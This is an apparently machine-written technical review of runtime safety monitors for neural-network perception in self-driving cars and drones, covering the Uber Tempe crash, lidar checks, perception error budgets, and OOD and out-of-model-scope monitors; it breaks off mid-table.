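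A monitor using the same predicted paths would have done little better. The condition "no object is in the car's path" would have evaluated as true until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Under Uber's braking limit, that was barely enough distance to stop, even if braking began immediately. But the object's successive positions would have shown it moving into the car's lane, so predicting the collision did not require knowing what the object was.

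The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, with a separate radar and camera, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But in a physical test by Thatcham Research, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

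The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of safety redundancy. Uber then changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run, and made its software keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. Volvo's system also had to recognise pedestrians, so a backup can use recognition as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the main system at the same time.

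### Checking the network against lidar geometry

Another way to avoid relying on the network is to choose a weaker objective that a simpler sensor can support. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) replace "do not hit a pedestrian" with "do not hit an obstacle". They point out that a vehicle can plan a collision-free route if it knows which areas are occupied, without knowing what occupies them. It needs only the distance to each obstacle, within a known error, and the line on the road that it must not cross.

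Their monitor compares the network's detections with those of a conventional lidar algorithm. In words, the requirement is:

always, if the lidar detects an obstacle that the car could hit, then the network has detected it too, or the car brakes

The algorithm works with a lidar that has a stack of lasers at fixed angles. On a flat road, each successive laser hits the ground further away. When the beams reach an upright surface, the points where they land climb instead. The algorithm calculates the slope between neighbouring points and treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. Because the beams spread out, a more distant obstacle has to be taller to be detectable. Bansal and colleagues show that the algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle that satisfies y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar.

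The bound gives a distance D within which the car must be able to stop, and so a maximum speed:

v_max = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

In this formula, a is the car's deceleration and L is the monitor's delay. The calculation is the same as for the robot that slows down near people, if the person stands still. For a car's rear end 0.75 metres high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, they calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. This implies that D is only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres.

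The assumed delay is optimistically short. In the paper's measurements, the monitor's two steps together took up to 48 milliseconds, which lowers the speed limit to about 17.4 m/s. If the monitor also had to wait up to 0.1 seconds for the next lidar scan, the limit would be about 16.7 m/s.

### What the lidar guarantee covers

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected and the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. This is a good result, but it depends on their own judgement of the doubtful cases, and many of the obstacles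 are the same objects in successive frames.

They also simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle, from various distances and at various speeds, while they deleted that vehicle from the network's output. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start, but above it there were more collisions than in that ideal case.

The guarantee has several conditions:

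- **The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.** A person walking into the car's path is outside the guarantee.
- **The obstacle must be tall enough.** Someone has to set the minimum height, and a child lying on the road may be below it.
- **The air must be clear enough.** By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With the simulated lidar, the maximum speed would fall to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in fog.
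- **The later processing must not remove the obstacle.** The proof covers the separation of obstacles from the ground, but not the steps that group points and filter out false detections.

The monitor also checks only whether an obstacle is missing from the network's output. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes if the network fails to detect the deer, but releases the brakes once the network detects it, even if the car then hits it. They defend this behavior because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the monitor cannot determine which is worse.

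The Tempe crash is one of those cited to motivate this work, but this monitor might not have prevented it. Uber's system had the woman on its object list under one label or another, so there was no missing object for the monitor to detect. A simple rule based on the distance and movement of lidar obstacles, regardless of what the network had detected, would have had a better chance of preventing the crash.

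Treating every obstacle alike also causes unnecessary braking. The 2026 design therefore lets the monitor use the network's lane detection. The monitor brakes for undetected obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee when only obstacle detection fails, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other.

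If both functions fail, the lane information makes the monitor less effective. Suppose every fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link. The chance of a fault reaching the planner is then 75% without a monitor, 50% with the original monitor and 62.5% with the new one. In the test system, both outputs come from a single end-to-end driving model, so any shared processing could make them fail together. The definition of independence doesn't exclude this, since it only rules out one function feeding the other.

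The lane rule also shows why the assumption of stationary obstacles matters. In Tempe, the woman was outside the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before impact, so until then this monitor would at most have released the throttle.

### Learning a formula from simulated failures

Engineers can also keep the original objective and search for observable signals that predict its violation. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) do this with a simulator, where the true position of every object is available. They write the objective in STL over these positions, then have a program learn a second STL formula that predicts violations from signals the car would have on the road.

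A perfect translation is usually out of reach because different situations can produce the same observations. For example, a black image could come from an empty road at night or from one with an unlit pedestrian. A formula that rejected every observation that could come from a dangerous situation would reject most observations, and the car would keep stopping. The aim is therefore to find the formula with the best balance of missed violations and false alarms.

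The program starts with a random formula, replaces part of it, fits the numerical thresholds and usually keeps the change if the result is better. It adds a large penalty if a formula misclassifies more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe runs. Without the penalty, a formula that classified every run as safe would score well, because accidents are rare. The researchers learned ten formulas from separate batches of 200 runs and added up their robustness values, classifying a run as safe if the total was positive.

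The monitor was tested on two simulated driving tasks. In one, a car had to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind a black car, while a box beside the road could confuse its vision system. In the other, it had to change lanes to avoid hitting traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle. The monitor had to predict violations 100 simulation steps ahead.

| | Following a car | Avoiding cones |
|---|---|---|
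| Unsafe runs in the training data | About 15% | About 5% |
| Violations predicted | 77% | 96% |
| Alarms that were correct | 95% | 81% |
| Time needed to learn the formulas | 16 hours | 1.3 hours |

In the following task, the monitor predicted 53 of 69 violations on average. Two of the three earlier methods predicted none, and the third predicted two. All three were still at least 80% accurate because most runs were safe.

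The formulas are short enough to read, which makes their weaknesses visible. One from the following task is:

◇₍from step 321₎ □ ( black pixels < 37.6 )

On a finite recording, "eventually always" is true exactly when the condition holds at the last step. After 321 steps, the formula therefore checks only whether the latest image has fewer than 38 black pixels. Nesterini and colleagues interpret this as not getting too close to a black object. That makes sense in a simulation with a black car and a dark box, but at night the monitor would constantly raise an alarm.

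A formula from the cones task requires the second-largest box that the car's neural network draws to be above a certain size. If the box is too small, the network has probably failed to identify the cones. Because the formula checks the network's output for signs of failure, it can detect a miss that an ordinary distance rule would overlook. But it works only because every simulated run contains three cones, whereas on an empty road a missing box would be correct.

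The test also evaluated the formula only once per run, 100 steps before the end. On a real road, nobody knows when a run will end, so the monitor has to evaluate the formula continuously, which creates many more chances for a false alarm. Nesterini and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only synthetic data from one field. Their results support using learned formulas for a narrow, repeated task that a simulator reproduces well, such as following a vehicle along a fixed route, with another safeguard for the violations the formulas miss.

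### Objectives that depend on meaning

For collision avoidance, recognising objects mainly helps the car avoid unnecessary stops and predict movement. Engineers can therefore split the emergency braking objective into a lidar rule that keeps the car from hitting any obstacle and a rule on the network's output that makes the car give pedestrians more room. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car does not leave the extra room but can still stop, within the limits of the lidar guarantee. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) similarly requires that the automated driving system not cause a collision with static obstacles.

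Other objectives, such as "do not enter a closed road", can't be usefully expressed without referring to what objects and signals mean. A lidar can measure the gap between two cones, but if the gap is wide enough for the car, it has the same geometry as an open lane. The closure may depend on the words on a sign or a police officer's gesture. A lidar rule also can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one. A learned formula might predict a closure from orange pixels, but it would probably fail when workers used a barrier of another colour.

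A road authority could send closures to the car electronically, which would replace recognition with an ordinary signal. Someone would have to keep the information accurate, as with the airport robot's map, and it would not cover a road the police had closed a minute earlier.

Where no such signal exists, the monitor has to use the network's output. Engineers can set limits on the errors the network may make and add detectors for unusual inputs. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for instance, combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor for the car's perception. Neither measure gives the monitor an independent check on whether a road is closed, so its protection still depends on how often the network is wrong and how many of those errors the detectors catch.

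## Deriving requirements for the perception component

No neural network detects every pedestrian in every image, so engineers need a perception requirement that limits the errors that could lead to harm and allows the rest. Losing track of a pedestrian for a single frame, a tenth of a second, rarely endangers them, but a car that loses track of them for two seconds may hit them.

Engineers find the limit on perception errors by working backwards from the hazards of the whole vehicle. The limit can then serve as a perception contract. The perception network's developers undertake to keep its errors within the limit, and the developers of the rest of the car show that the car is safe as long as the errors stay within it. *The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2022) provides a template for the safety argument that connects the safety of the vehicle to the performance of its perception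 component.

### Working back from a hazard to an error

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, derive such limits for a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle. They first apply HAZOP guide words to the car's behaviour. Applying "no" to braking gives an interruption of braking, and "less" gives insufficient braking. They then use a model of the car's motion to calculate how large each deviation must be to lead to a crash. Finally, they trace the deviation back through the driving software to the sequences of errors that could produce it. For instance, braking may stop because the object detector has lost the vehicle ahead.

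In their example, the car approaches at 15 m/s and normally brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop 5 metres behind the vehicle. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² if it has to. During an interruption it speeds up again, as it would on a clear road. The total length of the interruptions limits how bad the outcome can be:

| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
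| Under 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (lowest) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 (highest) |

The whole approach takes 150 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. Failing to brake in 18 or fewer of them cannot cause a crash, whichever steps they are.

Their equations imply that the shortest interruption that can cause a crash comes when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres from the vehicle. Earlier in the approach, the car can make up for lost braking by braking harder.

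A limit on total interruption time is cautious, because several short interruptions do less harm than a single long one at the worst moment. In one simulation, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, which a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can also cause. The limit therefore rules out some harmless sequences, but engineers can convert this single number into a maximum error rate for the detector. They have to repeat the calculation for other speeds, slopes and road surfaces within the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is meant to work.

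### A budget of missed frames

The detector can also miss an obstacle before the car has begun to brake. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show how many frames the detector can safely miss.

A car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 2.8 metres before braking and 16.1 metres while braking, so it needs about 19 metres to stop. If a pedestrian standing in its path becomes visible at 40 metres, the car has about 21 metres to spare, which it covers in 1.5 seconds. At 10 frames a second, the network can miss the pedestrian in 15 consecutive frames and the car can still stop in time.

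| Change | Stopping distance | Frames the network can miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 m | 15 |
| Speed of 30 km/h | 7.5 m | 39 |
| Speed of 60 km/h | 26.5 m | 8 |
| Deceleration of 4 m/s² | 26.9 m | 9 |
| Pedestrian visible only at 25 m | 18.9 m | 4 |

The rest of the software reduces the number of frames the network can miss. If the car responds to an object only after three detections in a row, that number falls from 15 to 13. It falls by one more if the pedestrian comes into view just after the camera has taken an image.

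A network's average miss rate is a poor guide to whether it meets such a requirement. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a network that misses someone once is likely to miss them again. If it missed 10% of frames at random, it would miss 15 in a row only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Testers therefore need to measure the longest run of misses in each approach, using recordings with every pedestrian labelled by hand.

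### Searching for situations where errors matter

For a more complicated braking system, a formula may not show when an error is dangerous. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, use simulation instead. They replace the image classifier with one that is always right and record the starting conditions from which the car avoids a collision. They then repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong. The "region of uncertainty" is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the first classifier but unsafe with the second. In this region, whether the car collides depends on the real classifier.

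They applied this to a simulated emergency brake whose specification was that the distance to a stationary vehicle ahead must always stay above zero. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network, AlexNet, to recognise the vehicle and put the brake controller on alert.

Next, they generated road pictures with the vehicle in different positions and at different levels of brightness, and looked for ones that AlexNet got wrong. They then ran the full simulation with those mistakes:

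| Starting speed and distance | Result of the misclassification |
|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Collision |
| 24 mph, 35 m | No collision |
| 25 mph, 45 m | No collision |
| 28 mph, 50 m | No collision |

At 25 mph, the same kind of mistake caused a collision from 40 metres but not from 45. When the researchers moved the vehicle ahead from the middle of the road to the right in the 27 mph case, AlexNet recognised it and the car stopped in time. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the system does not use the camera at that range.

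In a second experiment, a simulated car had to brake for cows. Its network was 95% accurate on the validation images, but most of the misclassified images the researchers tried in the simulator led to a collision.

The region of uncertainty could show when a monitor should be strict. However, whether the car is in that region depends on its distance to the obstacle, which it may not know if its camera has missed the obstacle. The car does know its speed, so the monitor could at least be less strict at speeds where no distance falls within the region. The method might also miss some harmful errors, because a classifier that is wrong only some of the time could disrupt a controller in ways that one that is always wrong does not.

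### Rating errors by the action they cause

Engineers also need to know which kinds of error are dangerous. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis (CFMEA) for this purpose. According to Ferreira and colleagues, it rates a classification error by the severity of the resulting control action.

Take the emergency brake that stops for pedestrians but slows only slightly for moving vehicles. An analysis along these lines might include the following rows:

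| True object | Network's output | What the car does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Nothing | Drives on | Hits the pedestrian |
| Pedestrian | Moving vehicle | Slows slightly | Hits the pedestrian |
| Moving vehicle | Pedestrian | Stops | A car behind runs into it |
| Adult | Child | Stops | No harm |

An accuracy score counts the last three errors equally, but a perception requirement could set a very low limit for the second error, a looser one for the third and none for the fourth. The ratings depend on the controller, so engineers have to review them whenever it changes. For example, if a new version of the controller drove more slowly near children, mistaking a child for an adult would no longer be harmless.

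### Checking detections without knowing the truth

A missed-frame budget is a perception requirement that cannot be monitored at runtime. Testers can check it on labelled recordings, but a monitor on the road has no labels. To count the frames in which the network missed a pedestrian, the monitor would need its own way to detect the pedestrian, and it could then brake without counting missed frames.

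A monitor can check whether the network's outputs are consistent with one another. For example, a detected person should not vanish from the middle of a road, and an object classified as a bicycle should not later be classified as a car. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks such conditions while the car is driving. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is poorly suited to these checks because it works with a fixed set of signals, whereas the number of objects changes from frame to frame. PerceMon instead uses a related language, Spatio-temporal Quality Logic, which can refer to "every object" in a frame and compare objects' identities, classes, confidence scores and bounding boxes.

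In simplified notation, its rule for consistent detection is:

∀a in this frame: ( confidence(a) > 0.8 ∧ a is away from the image edges ) → ∃b in the previous frame: ( b = a ∧ confidence(b) > 0.7 )

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The rule requires that if the network detects an object well inside the image with high confidence, it also detected that object one frame earlier. Objects near the edges are exempt because they may have just come into view.

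This rule detects objects that appear suddenly, but not ones that disappear. If the network stops detecting a pedestrian, the new frame contains no pedestrian for the rule to check, so the monitor raises no alarm until the network detects the pedestrian again. To catch the disappearance itself, an engineer would have to require every confident detection in the previous frame to have a match in the new one.

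A second rule is meant to require that an object's boxes in consecutive frames overlap by at least 30%. For an object a in the current frame, the printed formula requires the previous frame to contain some object b for which "if b is the same object as a, then their boxes overlap". Any object other than a satisfies this condition because the "if" part is false, so on a road with two cars, the rule would hold however far their boxes jumped. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix the formula.

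Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping out. They report only its speed, not how many perception failures it caught or how often it raised false alarms. The monitor took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about 0.6 milliseconds with ten, which is easily fast enough for a camera.

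The language can also express a rule that an object must keep its class, although they did not test this. In the Tempe crash, a monitor checking this rule could have raised an alarm 5.2 seconds before impact, when the system's label for the woman changed from "vehicle" to "unknown object". The monitor would have had to match her by position, because Uber's software treated her as a new object after each change. But labels may also flicker often in ordinary traffic, and a car that braked at every change would be hard to drive behind.

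If the network never detects a pedestrian, the list omits that pedestrian in every frame and satisfies all of these consistency rules, even though it is wrong. The rules are best at detecting brief flickers, many of which the missed-frame budget would tolerate. They cannot detect an unbroken run of misses that starts when the pedestrian comes into view, which is the case the budget was meant to exclude.

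### Driving rules on scene graphs

Other monitors check how the car responds to the objects it has detected. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) connects sensor data to driving rules with a scene graph, a network that describes a scene. Its nodes stand for things such as cars, lanes and stop signs, and its links stand for relations such as "in front of" or "controls this lane".

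In the doctoral dissertation *SD4AS*, Toledo (2025) reports that a rule language built on scene graphs can capture 76% of the rules in Virginia's driving code. Monitors using this language detected simulated cars drifting into the opposite lane on a curve, driving onto the median after a left turn and running through an intersection without stopping. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025) also formalises spatial rules for automated driving.

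*Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, by Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, describes a later monitor that also corrects the car. It uses six rules, each of which pairs a condition on the scene graph with a range of permitted acceleration commands. For example, if something is in the same lane within 10 metres ahead, the command must be between −1 and −0.25. If the driving software outputs 1, the monitor changes it to −0.25, the nearest permitted value.

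In tests on three driving systems in CARLA, the monitor made all three comply with the rules more often, and did at least as well as a system trained to comply. With fully accurate scene graphs, it could outperform all the existing techniques in the comparison. The difference comes from perception. A neural network called UniAD supplies the objects for the graph, so if it misses a stop sign, the graph contains no stop sign and the monitor does not apply the rule.

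This monitor still adds some protection against perception errors, since UniAD may detect something the driving system's own network missed, but both networks use the same sensors. UniAD is also too slow for real-time use at high rates. Running the monitor once a second reduced serious infractions, although a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres between checks.

Traffic rules are also a poor substitute for thresholds calculated from the car's motion. The car in the missed-frame example needs 19 metres to stop, so a rule that applies only within 10 metres would apply too late, and a command of −0.25 might brake too gently. The rules can also conflict over time. One requires a moving car to brake fully within 10 metres of a stop sign, and another requires a stopped car there to set off if the way is clear. As written, the first rule would apply again as soon as the car moved. Checking for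 conflicts at a single moment would miss this, because the car is never moving and stopped at once. A rule that lets the car go after one full stop needs a record of that stop, and *Scene Flow Specifications* extends scene-graph rules to richer conditions over time.

### From a drone's risk assessment to its monitor

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) follows the derivation from a risk assessment to a monitor on a neural network. The drone in the study weighs 7 kilograms, is about a metre across and flies medical equipment such as defibrillators over a city. If it falls from its usual height of 120 metres, it hits the ground at about 48 m/s. When it can no longer navigate but can still control its flight, it must use its camera to find a safe place to land.

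The hazard analysis rated possible outcomes by severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Hitting a person scores 4, for a single death, but a parachute reduces this to 2. Causing an accident between vehicles scores 5, for multiple deaths, and a parachute does not reduce this score because a drone drifting slowly onto a busy road can still cause a crash. The landing system must therefore always avoid busy roads and open a parachute over the chosen landing spot.

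This makes the perception task easier, because the network can recognise roads instead of finding every pedestrian, which is hard from high above a city.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The drone comes down on a busy road |
| Safety objective | The drone must not land on a busy road |
| Perception function | A network labels each pixel of the camera image, for example as road, tree or building |
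| Dangerous error | The network labels part of a road as something else |
| Monitorable requirement | Every pixel in the landing zone has a low score for road and for cars, even after allowing for uncertainty |
| Reaction | Reject the zone, then try another or end the flight |

The training images have no label for *busy* roads, so the researchers treat all roads and cars as forbidden. This is stricter than the objective and leaves the drone fewer places to land.

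To estimate uncertainty, the monitor runs the network ten times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off. If the scores vary widely, the prediction is uncertain. A pixel passes if, for the road label and each of the two car labels, the average score plus three standard deviations is at most 0.125, the score from a random guess among the eight labels. Checking a whole image this way took over a minute, so the monitor checks only the zone the network has proposed, which took less than 5 seconds.

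The first results were two example images. One was taken at sunset, unlike the training images, and the network clearly failed to recognise the road in it. The monitor flagged much of what the network missed, but the researchers note that it still failed to flag many areas containing roads.

A year later, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) measured how well such monitors work on 70 images, and repeated the test with five kinds of simulated disturbance. Buildings now counted as unsafe too. The first pass uses a reduced image to save time, so the simplest monitor ran the same network again on the proposed zone at full resolution.

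A second monitor added a hierarchy of labels based on CFMEA. It accepts a pixel if the network cannot distinguish "tree" from "human", since both are acceptable for a parachute landing, but rejects the zone if the network cannot distinguish "tree" from "road". The safety gain in the table is how much the monitor improved the choice of landing zone on average, measured on a hazard scale from 0 to 1.

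| Condition | Unsafe zones rejected: full resolution / with hierarchy | Safe zones rejected: full resolution / with hierarchy | Safety gain: full resolution / with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 82% / 90% | 11% / 19% | 0.144 / 0.122 |
| Changed brightness | 86% / 93% | 17% / 25% | 0.144 / 0.164 |
| Fog | 66% / 78% | 20% / 30% | 0.099 / 0.091 |
| Motion blur | 94% / 97% | 51% / 54% | 0.026 / 0.016 |
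| Shifted pixels | 70% / 81% | 14% / 25% | 0.134 / 0.053 |
| Defective pixels | 86% / 90% | 17% / 26% | 0.087 / 0.055 |

A monitor that detects more errors can make the drone less safe. The hierarchy caught more unsafe zones in every condition but lowered the safety gain in five of the six. It also rejected more safe zones, and when the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road.

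The uncertainty estimate from the 2021 design hardly changed the results and added about 30 seconds per image. Guerin and colleagues suggest that the estimate may have had little effect because only two of the network's layers have units that the method can switch off.

The landing system as a whole was much safer than opening the parachute on the spot. But the full-resolution monitor accepted 18% of unsafe zones in undisturbed images and 34% in fog, which falls far short of avoiding roads at all costs. It also runs the same network as the system it checks, so it will accept a road that the network fails to recognise at either resolution.

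### Hazard-targeted monitors since 2024

In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommended using hazard analysis to focus monitors on the errors and situations that matter, and said this idea had not yet been explored for machine learning. The drone's label hierarchy, which three of them had worked on, was already a partial exception.

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 focus monitors on safety-relevant situations without starting from a hazard table. The scene-graph monitors are based on traffic law. Nesterini and colleagues learn their formulas from simulated violations, and Bansal and colleagues check only for obstacles that the car could hit.

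*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines temporal formulas over embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents what a camera sees, rather than over named objects. The monitor therefore doesn't need a separate network to turn images into variables such as "distance to pedestrian". In several simulated tasks where a robot handles objects, its verdicts agreed closely with the true state of the scene. But a safety engineer would find it harder to review a condition on an embedding than one on a distance, and the monitor still relies on a learned model to represent the danger.

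With any of these methods, an engineer with a HAZOP or STPA table still has to work out by hand which perception errors lead to each hazard, as Guerin and colleagues did for the drone.

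## Monitoring the model's inputs and internal behaviour

Sometimes engineers cannot write any condition on the hazard itself. For example, an aircraft that locates the runway with a camera and a neural network may descend towards the wrong place if the network misplaces the runway. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers watch for changes in the data instead.

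Monitors for such networks instead check whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, or whether it is out-of-model-scope (OMS), meaning that this particular network produces the wrong output for it.

### Checking the operating conditions

An ODD monitor usually reads sensors other than the camera and checks that each value is within a stated range. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. The drone's network looks for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must not land if anyone there could be harmed. The monitor trusts the network only within these limits:

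| Observation | Permitted range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | People take up fewer pixels from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | Within 10° of straight down | People look different from the side |
| Position | Inside a geofence on the airfield | The background stays plain |

Rules like these are easy to monitor. Torens and colleagues check the height, speed and angle with RTLola. They chose the limits from the available training images and engineering judgement, without calculating when the network would start to miss people. The limits are therefore linked only indirectly to the safety objective. Engineers have some evidence that the network works within them, but little or none that it works outside them.

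Separate ranges also ignore combinations. An aircraft's acceptable landing speed may depend on the weather, for example, and experts can find such dependencies almost impossible to write down in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions instead. Each record i has a function αᵢ that equals 1 at the recorded conditions and falls towards 0 further away. For new conditions x, the method combines these functions into one score:

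α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

The system is inside its ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. Engineers set ζ using held-out records and a budget for false exclusions. With a budget of 1%, the monitor should wrongly exclude about 1% of new records from the same conditions. Engineers can also supply records known to be outside the ODD, and the method then narrows the functions near those records until it excludes them all. The budget limits false exclusions, but not how often the network is wrong inside the ODD.

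### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor examines the input itself. Torens and colleagues measure each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. They fit a curve to the distribution of each measure in the training images and flag a new image if any of its values is too rare. Because checking each value separately can miss an odd combination of ordinary values, they also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the four measures vary together.

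Engineers set the threshold by choosing how much data to reject. If they reject more images, the network should do better on the rest, but it will be available less often. Unlike a braking distance, the threshold doesn't come from a calculation of when somebody would get hurt. It relates to the safety objective through the general observation that networks tend to do worse on data unlike their training data.

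Such a monitor can still be very good at detecting a broken sensor. On one flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value was at most 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on flights within the ODD. Any threshold between those values would have separated the taped-lens flight from the others. According to Ferreira and colleagues, simple image statistics are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather but miss subtler changes, such as a new kind of object.

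### Detecting signs of an error

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) for inputs that a network gets wrong. An OMS monitor checks the network's internal values or output for signs of such an error. It might reject outputs with low confidence scores, or run the network several times with random units switched off, as the emergency-landing drone did. The consistency rules for objects in successive frames are also OMS monitors.

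Another kind of OMS monitor checks whether a network's internal values fall within ranges recorded from training images. Just before its final output, the network represents each detection as a list of numbers. Engineers collect these lists for the training images, group similar ones and record the smallest and largest value at each position in the list. These ranges define a box for each group. During operation, the monitor flags any detection whose list falls outside every box.

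The boxes should include only correct detections. In one test, a network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these outliers can stretch the boxes greatly. Leaving such images out raised the share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

A box monitor takes its limits from the training data. Monitors that produce a score need a threshold, which engineers can choose by testing how many wrong and correct outputs it rejects. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of threshold selection, evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong outputs and accept correct ones, regardless of whether the input resembles the training data. Rejecting wrong outputs is closer to the safety objective than rejecting unfamiliar inputs, although many wrong outputs are harmless.

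The names overlap because many published "OOD detectors" use the network's internal values. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies such detectors as OMS monitors. Unusual internal values could result from a strange image or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one.

### Why unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs differ

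Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

scope of f = { x : f(x) is the correct answer }

A network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor can reject correct outputs and accept errors.

When a set of photographs was brightened in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. It isn't obvious at which step the images become "out of distribution". If the monitor rejects all the brightened images, it discards the first brightened set, where the network is right about four times in five. Wherever the boundary is, the monitor also accepts the 6.3% of original images that the network gets wrong.

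A better OOD detector would not solve this. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect one by giving it the true label, familiar or unfamiliar, for every image. They tested it with two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained kinds of object the network had never learned, so every answer on them was wrong. Even in those tests, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were distorted or deliberately altered to fool the network. The exact figures depend on the mix of images in each test. However, any OOD detector working as intended accepts all familiar images, including those the network gets wrong.

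The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. In a comparison of six real monitors, a box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who picked a monitor by its published out-of-distribution (OOD) score could easily pick the wrong one.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

An evaluation has to measure both how much safety a monitor adds and how much work it costs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures. Let S be a score for how safely the system behaves after an output and W a score for how much of its work it gets done. The network is f, the monitor is m, and f* is an imaginary network that is always right. Averaged over all situations in the ODD:

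safety gain = average of S(f with m) − S(f)

residual hazard = average of S(f*) − S(f with m)

availability cost = average of W(f) − W(f with m)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. The simplest way to calculate all three is to treat every wrong output as equally dangerous and count images:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Network is wrong** | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
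| **Network is right** | Availability cost | Useful output |

Each measure is then the number of images in its cell divided by the number of all images.

Counting images can give a very misleading picture. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose network has to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if a detection appeared suddenly. They ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults and scored the same monitor in two ways:

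| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
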